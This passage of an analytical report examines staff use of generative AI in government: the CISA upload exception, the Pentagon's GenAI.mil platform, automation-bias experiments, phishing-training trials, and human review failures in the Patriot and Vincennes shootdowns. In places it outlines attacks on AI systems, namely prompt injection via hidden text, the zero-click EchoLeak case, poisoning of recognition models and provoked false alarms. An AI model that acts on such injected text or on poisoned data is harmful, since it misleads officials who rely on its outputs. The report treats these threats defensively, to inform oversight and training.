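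In a letter, Senate Judiciary Committee chairman Grassley (2026) asked Gottumukkala for the documents, the reasons for the exception, its intended and actual scope, and the review's findings. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. Later in February the department moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). A senior official told MeriTalk that Gottumukkala had done "a remarkable job", so the move is poor evidence that he was penalised.

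If CISA's account is right, this was authorised access, but it is unclear whether the permission covered those documents. An exception that names only the tool leaves a busy user to decide which documents it covers. It would be safer to specify which data the person may enter, through which account and until what date, and to have software enforce as much of that as it can. By the officials' account, the sensors detected the uploads but did not block them, since the department had to work out afterwards what had been uploaded.

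The information office also had to rule on a request from Gottumukkala, the head of its own agency. One official claimed that he "forced CISA's hand". A department official outside the agency could have refused more easily.

One disputed case cannot show that senior people leak more, but two surveys suggest they use AI tools more. In Esnaashari and colleagues' survey, 77% of supervisors had used generative AI, against 62% of other staff. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes a Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees, not specifically in government, in which 59% of all respondents and 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved AI tools. Senior people also tend to handle more sensitive papers, so their exceptions should be narrower than a clerk's, although rank makes it easier for them to get broad ones.

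### GenAI.mil as the approved alternative

The other approach is to give staff an official tool good enough that they have little reason to use unapproved ones. The US Defense Department has tried this on a very large scale with GenAI.mil, which has offered commercial models to service members, civilian employees and contractors since December 2025. Staff have also built their own agents on the platform.

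Before that, the forces mostly had chatbots built in-house, such as the Air Force's NIPRGPT. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. By the beginning of July 2026, GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In late September Mazol still gave the total as 1.7 million, out of 3 million personnel (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*), so growth had apparently slowed. The total seems to include anyone who has ever tried the platform, so Mazol's estimate that about 500,000 people use generative AI nearly every day is a better guide to working habits.

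Orders from above help explain the numbers. In January 2026 the Marine Corps made GenAI.mil its default platform and required commands to get approval before developing or buying other AI tools. It also announced that NIPRGPT was being phased out (Smith, 2026, *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform*). A Navy memorandum of 28 January gave all commands until 30 April to move to GenAI.mil and 15 days to report every generative AI tool they used or planned to use (Edwards, 2026, *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI*).

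Users may enter controlled unclassified information, which the platform is accredited to handle at Impact Level 5, a departmental cloud security standard. They may not enter classified material, health records or information that identifies a person. Mazol said the department would also bring the newest commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks.

The rule on personal information excludes a lot of work from GenAI.mil. A clerk in a personnel office, whose documents nearly all contain names, cannot use it for most of the job without breaking the rule. The rule would also have forbidden the spreadsheet that leaked in New South Wales. Still, if a clerk breaks the rule on GenAI.mil, the data stays in an accredited system, which is better than a personal account.

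The department's choice of models has also lagged behind what staff know from home. The department agreed with OpenAI in early February to add ChatGPT, but the military version went live only on 31 August, according to *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026). ChatGPT was the tool generative AI users named most often in Esnaashari and colleagues' survey. Anyone in the forces who preferred it had to wait almost seven months or use it outside the department's platform.

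Critics object that a single popular platform creates a new weakness. The opinion article *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Cody, 2026) argues that more users, credentials and stored projects give foreign intelligence services more ways in. Cody's main worry is discipline, because people often disclose more to a conversational program than to a human or a questionnaire, and a tool they use every day soon feels ordinary. Cody does not believe training can solve this.

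The platform's design partly supports the objection. GenAI.mil keeps chat histories, so someone who stole one planner's login might read months of questions and learn what the unit was preparing. The orders to consolidate also increase dependence on the platform, so a flaw or a long outage would affect every service at once. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the spread of AI "scares me", mainly because there is not enough computing capacity to run it.

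The services that ordered the move reply that central control is safer. The Navy says GenAI.mil lets people use commercial AI under strict data controls, and the Marine Corps wants central approval so that other tools are secure and work together. The platform also offers models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, which reduces dependence on any one supplier but not on the platform itself.

Cody acknowledges that the rollout has not yet led to a catastrophic breach, but does not compare the platform with what staff would otherwise use. If they used thousands of personal accounts, the department could not see what had leaked or close the accounts. One of Cody's examples, in which users of a forum for the computer game *War Thunder* posted restricted military material to win arguments about weapons, did not involve AI. On balance, the single platform looks safer than scattered accounts, provided the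 department monitors it closely and limits what one login can retrieve. Officials' user numbers can't be used to check whether it does either.

### Do bans or approved tools reduce leakage?

No published study appears to have measured this. Bello and Hastings do conclude that prohibition leaves risk close to where it started while layered technical controls reduce it substantially, but the conclusion comes from a model whose numbers are partly assumptions. One of its measures is the gap between the protections that governance frameworks promise and those an organisation can enforce on personal accounts. The formula is

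G = G₀ × (1 − 0.9 × T)

where G₀ is the gap at the start and T is the share of seven kinds of technical control that the organisation has in place. A ban on paper has none of them, so T is 0 and the gap stays exactly at G₀. With three of the seven, the gap shrinks by 39%, and with all seven by 90%. The formula therefore assumes that a ban achieves nothing. It also says little about bans like CISA's or Eindhoven's, which use technical blocks, because the model counts blocking software as a control. Bello and Hastings state openly that the model shows a direction of effect and that testing it is work for the future.

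Evidence on whether approved tools reduce unapproved use is no better. *Small Purchases, Big Risks*, a blog post by the consultancy Forrester, cites an EY survey in which 72% of US federal respondents and 59% of state and local ones said their agency had made an AI tool available. Forrester adds that unapproved use continues where such tools exist, but does not say how much. GenAI.mil's growth shows that people will use an official tool when they have one and their superiors tell them to, but not that they stopped using unapproved ones. By September, 1.3 million of the department's personnel had not used the platform at all.

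There is still a fair argument for providing an approved tool before blocking public ones. Staff who switch send the same documents to a system under the employer's rules, even if the number of uploads rises. The block then removes the easiest remaining way to use public tools, and fewer staff have a reason to look for another. Jan van der Put, an ethical hacker whose security company works for the Dutch government, told the broadcaster NOS that a total ban is not the solution, and that an organisation that offers its staff something can also monitor how they use it.

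A public body could test this at modest cost. The Navy could have compared attempted uploads to public chatbots between commands that moved to GenAI.mil early and those that moved late. Eindhoven could repeat its one-month sample now that the block is in place, although the count would still miss what staff do on their own phones.

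## Does training users make AI systems more secure?

An office that has given its staff an approved tool still has to teach them to use it safely. Training can have three different aims, and a course that achieves one may not help with the others.

User training has three aims. Staff should handle data properly, which means knowing what they may put into which tool. They should recognise an attack, for example by noticing that an email or a chatbot's answer is an adversary's work. They should also trust advice to the right degree, accepting a system's recommendation when it is probably right and stopping the system when it is probably wrong. An official in the housing ministry who never pastes a case file into a public chatbot might still approve a summary that an applicant has falsified with hidden text.

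Data handling looks the easiest to teach because it mostly requires knowing the rules. The surveys of public servants in Singapore and New Zealand measure only whether people think they know those rules, and no published trial seems to have tested whether guidance reduces leaks. Researchers have studied the other two aims in more depth.

### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) examined how people's knowledge of AI affects their response to its advice. The experiment had 9,000 participants, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Sweden, China and Russia. The samples represented all adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented urban adults.

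Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by a few visible features. They practised five times with feedback, then completed ten test rounds. In each round, they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. After most answers, they received advice labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

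Horowitz and Kahn also combined each person's knowledge of AI, experience with it and familiarity with the subject into one index. People at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with some background and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding. In their view, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot can judge when to check it.

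The percentages measure influence rather than error, because they count every change of answer, whether the AI corrected a mistake or caused one. The top of the curve also rests on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI completely correctly. Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already knew different amounts about AI, and who surely differed in other ways too; they did not train anyone. Even so, the result is a warning to an agency that plans a one-hour introduction to AI for everybody, because the course might move staff from the bottom of the index to the middle, where an AI system's advice sways people most.

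### The West Point experiment

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

This time they also looked for errors, but only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against the guide, and only when an AI gave advice. They counted switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias, and not following correct advice as algorithm aversion.

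| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (regression estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two sets of figures for wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, or 1,180 in all, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice. That makes about 524 rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 in the table, so the 516 must include rounds in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The AI was wrong in about half of the 516, or 258. Twenty errors in 258 rounds is 7.8%, and the same calculation for the public gives 18.0%. The regression, which covers only rounds with wrong advice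 and adjusts for differences between the groups such as age, sex and practice scores, gives nearly the same result.

The regression's figures are more useful for security because they estimate how often people would follow wrong advice if an attacker made the system give it. A cadet would follow about one wrong recommendation in 12, and a young civilian more than one in six. The estimate for cadets is imprecise, but its 95% confidence interval (4.4% to 12.1%) does not overlap with the public's (15.0% to 21.3%).

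The same arithmetic casts doubt on the figures for right advice. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, 229 refusals would mean that cadets rejected good advice almost nine times out of ten. More probably, the count includes cadets who already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

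A rough correction suggests that the cadets were much better than the public at using good advice, as well as at resisting bad advice, although the published percentages for algorithm aversion are almost equal. The correction assumes that each group's first answers were right as often as during practice, which was 77% of the time for the cadets and 52% for the public. On that assumption, the cadets received correct advice after a wrong first answer in only about 59 rounds, and took it in about half of them. The public took such advice only about a fifth of the time.

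### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI probably explain the cadets' better judgement, but say they cannot prove it. Every West Point cadet, whatever their degree subject, learns about military technology and working with AI. The cadets scored much higher than the public on the AI index, 0.41 against 0.25. They were also more enthusiastic about AI's potential benefits but more doubtful that it is more accurate than people, which is a desirable combination in an officer who has to use it.

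Timing is one of several other possible explanations. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI's mistakes familiar to millions of people. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. The first point is true of the task, but the experiment also depends on how far people trust an AI adviser, which may well have changed.

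Differences in skill are a more serious problem for the comparison. The only possible answers were friendly or enemy, so the public's practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to accept advice from a system that, according to the survey, has been extensively tested, so it seems harsh to call this bias. A gap between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

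In the regression, neither people's background in AI nor their attitude to it had a detectable effect on whether they followed wrong advice. This casts some doubt on the idea that lessons about AI made the cadets more careful, because we would then expect people who knew more about AI to be more careful in general.

People were also not randomly assigned to West Point. The academy selects its students, 72% of the cadets were men compared with 43% of the public sample, and the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets' course director invited them to take part, and they received a small amount of course credit, so they may have concentrated harder. An academy could settle much of this by teaching its AI material to a randomly chosen half of a year group one term early, then giving both halves the aircraft task before the other half learns it.

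Attackers can exploit users who trust an AI system too much or too little. An attacker who has poisoned a recognition model can rely on users who follow advice too readily to act on its false identifications. When users are too quick to reject advice, an attacker can make the system useless without controlling it, for instance by provoking a few obvious false alarms so that the crew ignores the next real one. Rejecting correct advice can also be deadly when no attacker is involved. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who in 1988 rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down.

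In the survey, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was unfinished. The young civilians changed theirs almost equally often in both cases. The cadets' behaviour is sensible as long as what they are told is true, but an attacker who corrupts a system after testing benefits from the trust that the tests created.

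The experiment also leaves out a common kind of attack. Participants always gave their own answer before any advice arrived, so Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people notice a danger when the system gives no warning. Camouflage that hides a vehicle from a drone's image model creates this situation, because the operator receives no recommendation that they could question.

### What phishing trials suggest about recognising attacks

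Phishing messages trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Researchers have studied how to train people against them for about 20 years, making phishing training the best-studied way of teaching ordinary employees to recognise an attack.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. Between January and October 2023, the security team sent each employee eight simulated phishing emails, about one a month. Each employee was randomly assigned to one of five groups for the whole trial. Control-group employees who clicked on the link saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a lesson, either a page to read or an interactive exercise. The lesson covered either phishing in general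 or the particular email that had fooled them.

Averaged over the ten emails in the trial, just under 14% of the control group and about 12% of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The effect is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). An attacker usually needs only one person to click. If ten people received an average email from this trial and decided independently, at least one would click 77% of the time in an untrained office and 72% of the time in a trained one.

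The content of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a change in the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

Ho and colleagues offer two reasons for the weak effect. Only people who click receive the lesson, so in a typical round it reached about one employee in ten. Most of those who received it also paid little attention. Over half of the visits to the lesson pages lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the lessons. People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of later clicking than people who were given one but did not finish it, though those who finished may have been more conscientious to start with. For the pages that people only had to read, each additional lesson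 completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

Employees also had to take a general security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently someone had taken it and how likely they were to click. This part of the research was a non-randomised comparison of people with recent and older training, so it would have missed a benefit that lasted for years. But earlier studies suggest that the benefit wears off within months, in which case people who had just taken the course should have done better.

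Other studies disagree, and some suggest that training can do harm. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that lessons shown after a click could make people more susceptible to phishing. According to Ho and colleagues, Lain's smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a slight benefit, but no greater than that of emails warning staff about the consequences of failing again. It also cautions that such training can cause misunderstandings and overconfidence.

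Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed the records of 19,341 university employees. They estimate that clicking on a simulated phishing email and then seeing a lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next one by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the data cannot fully separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click. The increase largely disappeared when the lesson explained how attackers exploit emotions and mental shortcuts, or encouraged people to report suspicious messages.

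*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports that employees became less susceptible to phishing in a 12-month study of continuous training with more than 1,300 people in 20 organisations. But everyone took part, so there was apparently no untrained group for comparison. Click rates range from 2% to 31% depending on the email, so the effect of sending a few messages that are easier to spot towards the end of a programme can be mistaken for learning. In Britain, CREST's *Phishing your staff* concludes that brief simulated phishing training makes staff less susceptible without harming their productivity or making them anxious.

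The large randomised trials deserve the most weight, and they suggest that training helps only a little, if at all. HR Dive reports that the San Diego researchers advised organisations to focus instead on technical protections such as two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. The equivalent for an AI assistant is a limit on what it can open and send.

Prompt injection is probably harder to teach people to recognise than phishing, because a phishing email has to deceive a reader who can see it. EchoLeak worked without any click by the employee, and no course could have taught them to spot it in time. Staff can learn to notice some symptoms, such as an unexpected link in an answer, a summary that contradicts the letter it summarises, or an agent that does something nobody requested, but by then the attack may already have caused harm.

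Training people to report what they notice is more promising. In the 15-month company experiment, Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports quickly revealed new phishing campaigns, that people kept reporting over long periods, and that the organisation could cope with the workload. A defence based on reports may need only one attentive employee to succeed. Similarly, an official who reports a strange summary from an AI system could protect every office that has received a similar letter, provided the report goes to someone who understands what might have happened.

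### What builders and security staff know

For a long time, few people who received such a report would have known what to do with it. For the Microsoft study *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, four of them in government. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Three, all government bodies, gave no usable answer about their tools. Of the remaining 25, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already safe against such attacks, and some organisations that bought machine learning as a service expected the supplier to protect them.

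In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners. Of these, 82% said they knew about machine learning, but only 34.5% about security and 28.7% about attacks on machine learning. Five described incidents that Grosse and colleagues classed as such attacks. In one, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling, which damaged the models. In two others, self-driving vehicles had misread images, and the practitioners doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose, so even specialists had trouble telling an attack from an accident.

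Both studies are dated, because they were done before most organisations used language models. More recent evidence is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with education or work experience in security, but not with a background in machine learning. With 12 participants, this is only a hint, but it fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that practitioners who knew about such attacks worried about them more.

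Kakkad and colleagues also tried teaching with games. They had 15 students play two security games, one of which involved feeding false data to a bakery's chatbot until it misclassified a cookie. Afterwards, more students saw a connection between machine learning and security, and more thought that such games were a good way to learn about machine learning. The survey measured opinions and did not test whether the students could protect a real system.

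The spread of tools for building AI systems, such as those on GenAI.mil, is a concern if knowing how to build these systems does not make people think about attackers. Someone who connects an agent to an outside mailbox makes a more important security decision than someone who asks it a question. A short lesson at the moment of connection would reach people as they make that decision, whereas phishing lessons reach people only after they have made a mistake. Nobody seems to have tested such a lesson yet.

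### Fewer courses, more about AI

The US Defense Department is making general security training less frequent while adding AI to it. DefenseScoop reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the forces on 30 September 2025 to spend less time on such training. His memorandum, the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025), relaxes how often people must take courses on cybersecurity and on controlled unclassified information. It also calls for automated information management that would make some training unnecessary. Hegseth did not say how often people should now take the courses.

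The services and the Pentagon then chose different intervals. The U.S. Army's *Amendment to Army Policy on Cybersecurity and Privacy Training Frequency* (2026), dated 27 February, replaced the annual cybersecurity course with one every five years for soldiers and civilian employees. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon eyes 3-year cyber training requirement, overriding new Army policy*, the department's security chief, Aaron Bishop, decided on three years for military personnel just over a month later. An Army spokesman said it would follow the department's guidance once that was final, but did not confirm a change to three years.

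The U.S. Navy adopted the three-year interval for sailors in *Modification to NAVADMIN 084/26* (2026), issued on 31 August. Its civilian employees and contractors must still take the course every year because a federal information security law requires it. A sailor and a civilian who share an office and use the same AI platform therefore have different training requirements, for legal reasons unrelated to how either uses AI.

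Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, told DefenseScoop that the Army had found no difference in security outcomes between annual training and less burdensome ways of raising awareness. The San Diego results are consistent with this, so dropping the yearly course may do little to weaken resistance to phishing. But clicks on phishing links don't show whether someone knows which documents they may give a chatbot. Those rules also change quickly. GenAI.mil opened only in December 2025, with its own list of permitted and forbidden data, and someone who takes a course every three years could follow outdated rules for a long time. A reminder on the login screen would be cheaper than an annual course and easier to keep current. The new policy makes commanders responsible for tailoring training to their units' risks, but some analysts told DefenseScoop that leaving this to busy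 commanders was risky.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515 ("Incorporation of artificial intelligence considerations into cybersecurity training")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, became law on 18 December 2025. It gives the department one year to add material on the particular cybersecurity challenges of AI to the mandatory course for service members and civilian employees. The longer intervals between courses weaken this requirement, since a sailor who took the old course in November 2026 need not take the new one until November 2029. Section 1515 also lets the department decide what people should learn about AI and how to check whether they have learned it.

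A further requirement, announced in November 2026, applies to specialists. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Mark Gorak, a senior official in the department's information office, said in a speech that training for all its cybersecurity roles would now include AI. Gorak put this workforce at about 240,000, with 24,000 posts unfilled. That is roughly 8% of the department's 3 million personnel, so the requirement does not cover most people who use GenAI.mil. It is unclear from his remarks how much of the training will cover protecting AI systems and how much will cover using AI for other security work. Training in protecting AI systems would address the gap that Kumar and Grosse found.

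Nearly 60 states had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. As Kahn and colleagues quote it, the declaration asks states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what it can and cannot do and to reduce the risk of automation bias. A state could check whether its training achieves this with a task like the one at West Point, which took the cadets a median of 12 minutes. The task would have to include some wrong advice, and the state would have to give it to some people before the course and to others after it. It would also have to count separately how often people accept bad recommendations and how often they refuse good ones.

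## Can a person checking the output stop an attacked or mistaken system?

Even a well-trained reviewer can stop a bad output only with enough time, information from outside the system under review, the skill to interpret it and the authority to refuse. Errors must also occur often enough to keep the reviewer looking for them. An organisation can truthfully state that a person approves every decision even if any of these conditions is missing.

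A checker's time is the easiest limit to calculate. If an official in the housing ministry has to release 100 drafted replies in a seven-hour day, each gets about four minutes, which is rarely enough to read both the letter and the case file.

Managers more easily overlook the need for independent information. If hidden text makes the assistant list a missing document as present, an official who sees only the assistant's summary cannot notice the error and can judge only whether the summary is plausible. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a British example that did not involve AI. A faulty accounting system at the Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. People believed the system's figures, although a software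 fault was far more likely than theft by hundreds of them.

People lose skills when they approve work they no longer do themselves, or practise only part of it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot air defence batteries had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied.

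Formal authority to refuse a system's output can be hard to use. A caseworker whose manager counts closed cases loses time with every refusal, and a crew that thinks a missile is heading for its own radar may die if it waits.

People pay less attention when a system is nearly always right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, found that people over-relied more on consistently accurate automation than on automation whose accuracy varied. An official who reads 50 letters a day from an assistant that makes an error in one letter per 1,000 will see one error every four working weeks on average, and an attacker can choose which letter contains it.

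### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In 2003 its software classified targets by criteria that people had programmed, unlike today's AI models. Its crews still had much the same job as anyone who reviews an AI recommendation.

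On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer mistook the descending aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for identifying these missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world. The Patriot's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

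The crew did check, by sending the coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They received no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. But the missing reply was also one of the computer's criteria for a hostile missile, so the check repeated evidence the computer had already used.

A wider picture of the airspace would have given the crew a more independent check. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped the crew. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its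 path changed.

After this accident, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, explains how that went wrong. Units left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made them ready. Little more than a week later, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile hit a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

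The officer providing the second look ordered the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the order caused them to fire. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles during a campaign with about 41,000 coalition flights. Adding the two mistaken shots makes 11 engagements, 18% of which hit friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, gives 25% because it also counts an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery. Nobody died.

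Two mistaken shots in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. Because nearly everything in the sky was friendly, even such rare mistakes made up a large share of the alarms, though the error rate would look excellent in a product test. A fraud detector in a benefits office has the same problem if almost all claimants are honest. The people who review its alarms need to know how many are false, and they cannot work that out from a low error rate across all claims.

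The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. But Hawley considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew becomes a fully automated one. He had warned about the Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, an Army general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

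No enemy caused either shootdown, but an enemy who could create a false track would have faced the same crews, with the same habits and about a minute to decide.

### What the crew of the USS Vincennes saw and reported

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare the sailors' accounts with second-by-second recordings of the data in Aegis.

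The recordings show an airliner climbing steadily until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. But just before the captain decided to fire, a sailor reported that it was descending. Several crew members later remembered altitudes of about 7,800 feet. The aircraft was at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

An earlier mistake had made the crew readier to believe they were under attack. The sailor who supervised identification briefly received a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner on his console, but his equipment was still picking up signals from around the airport because its reception window did not move with the selected target. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never linked it to Flight 655, but the crew began to call the airliner an F-14.

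Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was also directing the fight with the gunboats. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude as it changed. His air defence adviser had the correct altitude on a small display directly in front of him, but relied on colleagues' reports instead of looking at it. Three other sailors supported the report of a descent. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

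The crew of the Vincennes also asked the commander of US forces in the Gulf to agree to the shot. He agreed, provided they warned the aircraft first, but he had no usable data link and could not check anything they told him, so his approval added no information. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, had looked at the same aircraft and judged it harmless. The published timeline, from which censors removed many entries, does not record that he told the Vincennes.

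The inquiry does not support the claim, made in both the later CSET paper and the later West Point study, that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew did not accept this. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. Aegis had the right altitude, speed and identification code. Civilian aircraft use this code, but military aircraft can send it too, so it did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner.

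The crew believed a stray reading from one piece of equipment and overlooked the correct figures on another, mainly because they trusted each other. This makes the case a poor example of people distrusting a machine, although it is often used as one. However, the inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the data from Aegis.

It is still unclear why trained sailors reported that the aircraft was descending. The inquiry suggested that stress led them to fit what they saw to the attack they expected, or that somebody read out the falling distance as if it were altitude. *Machine Failing* puts more blame on the display, which showed the current altitude but not whether the aircraft was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would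 show this. The inquiry's report does not mention RCA, although it names the captain more than 70 times.

*Machine Failing* also describes a possible mix-up of track numbers, the labels operators use to call up an aircraft. The airliner's number changed from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 passed to a US Navy aircraft far away. Anyone who then called up 4474 would have received the wrong aircraft's data. The inquiry ruled out a related fault in the data link, but its timeline shows that an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and saw an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it had been flying at about 380. The similarity between 445 and 448 knots gives the explanation some support but does not prove it.

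### How the Army and the Navy used similar systems

Kahn and colleagues at CSET compared the two cases because Patriot and Aegis can do nearly the same things. Either system can leave identification to its operators, recommend a target, or fire by itself unless a person stops it. The Army and Navy used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and critics described the training as rote drills that gave crews little practice in judgement. In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. On Aegis ships, the Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and warned them in a training manual that the identification equipment might malfunction.

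CSET concludes that the Army built in a bias towards the machine and the Navy a bias towards people, and that neither approach prevented accidents. The comparison supports the point that an organisation can decide how far its staff rely on a system, whatever the system can do. It can't show which policy is safer, because the two services faced different threats 15 years apart and CSET does not count how often either approach prevented a mistake.

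The manual is also weak evidence about the Vincennes, because the Navy published it in 1991, three years after the accident. It tells sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if they have little time and receive no correct identification signal. The Patriot crew made much the same assumption about the Tornado. When time is short, a policy that favours human judgement may therefore lead to the same decision to fire as one that favours the machine.

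### The school in Minab

In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven combines data from many sources and uses image recognition to help find targets.

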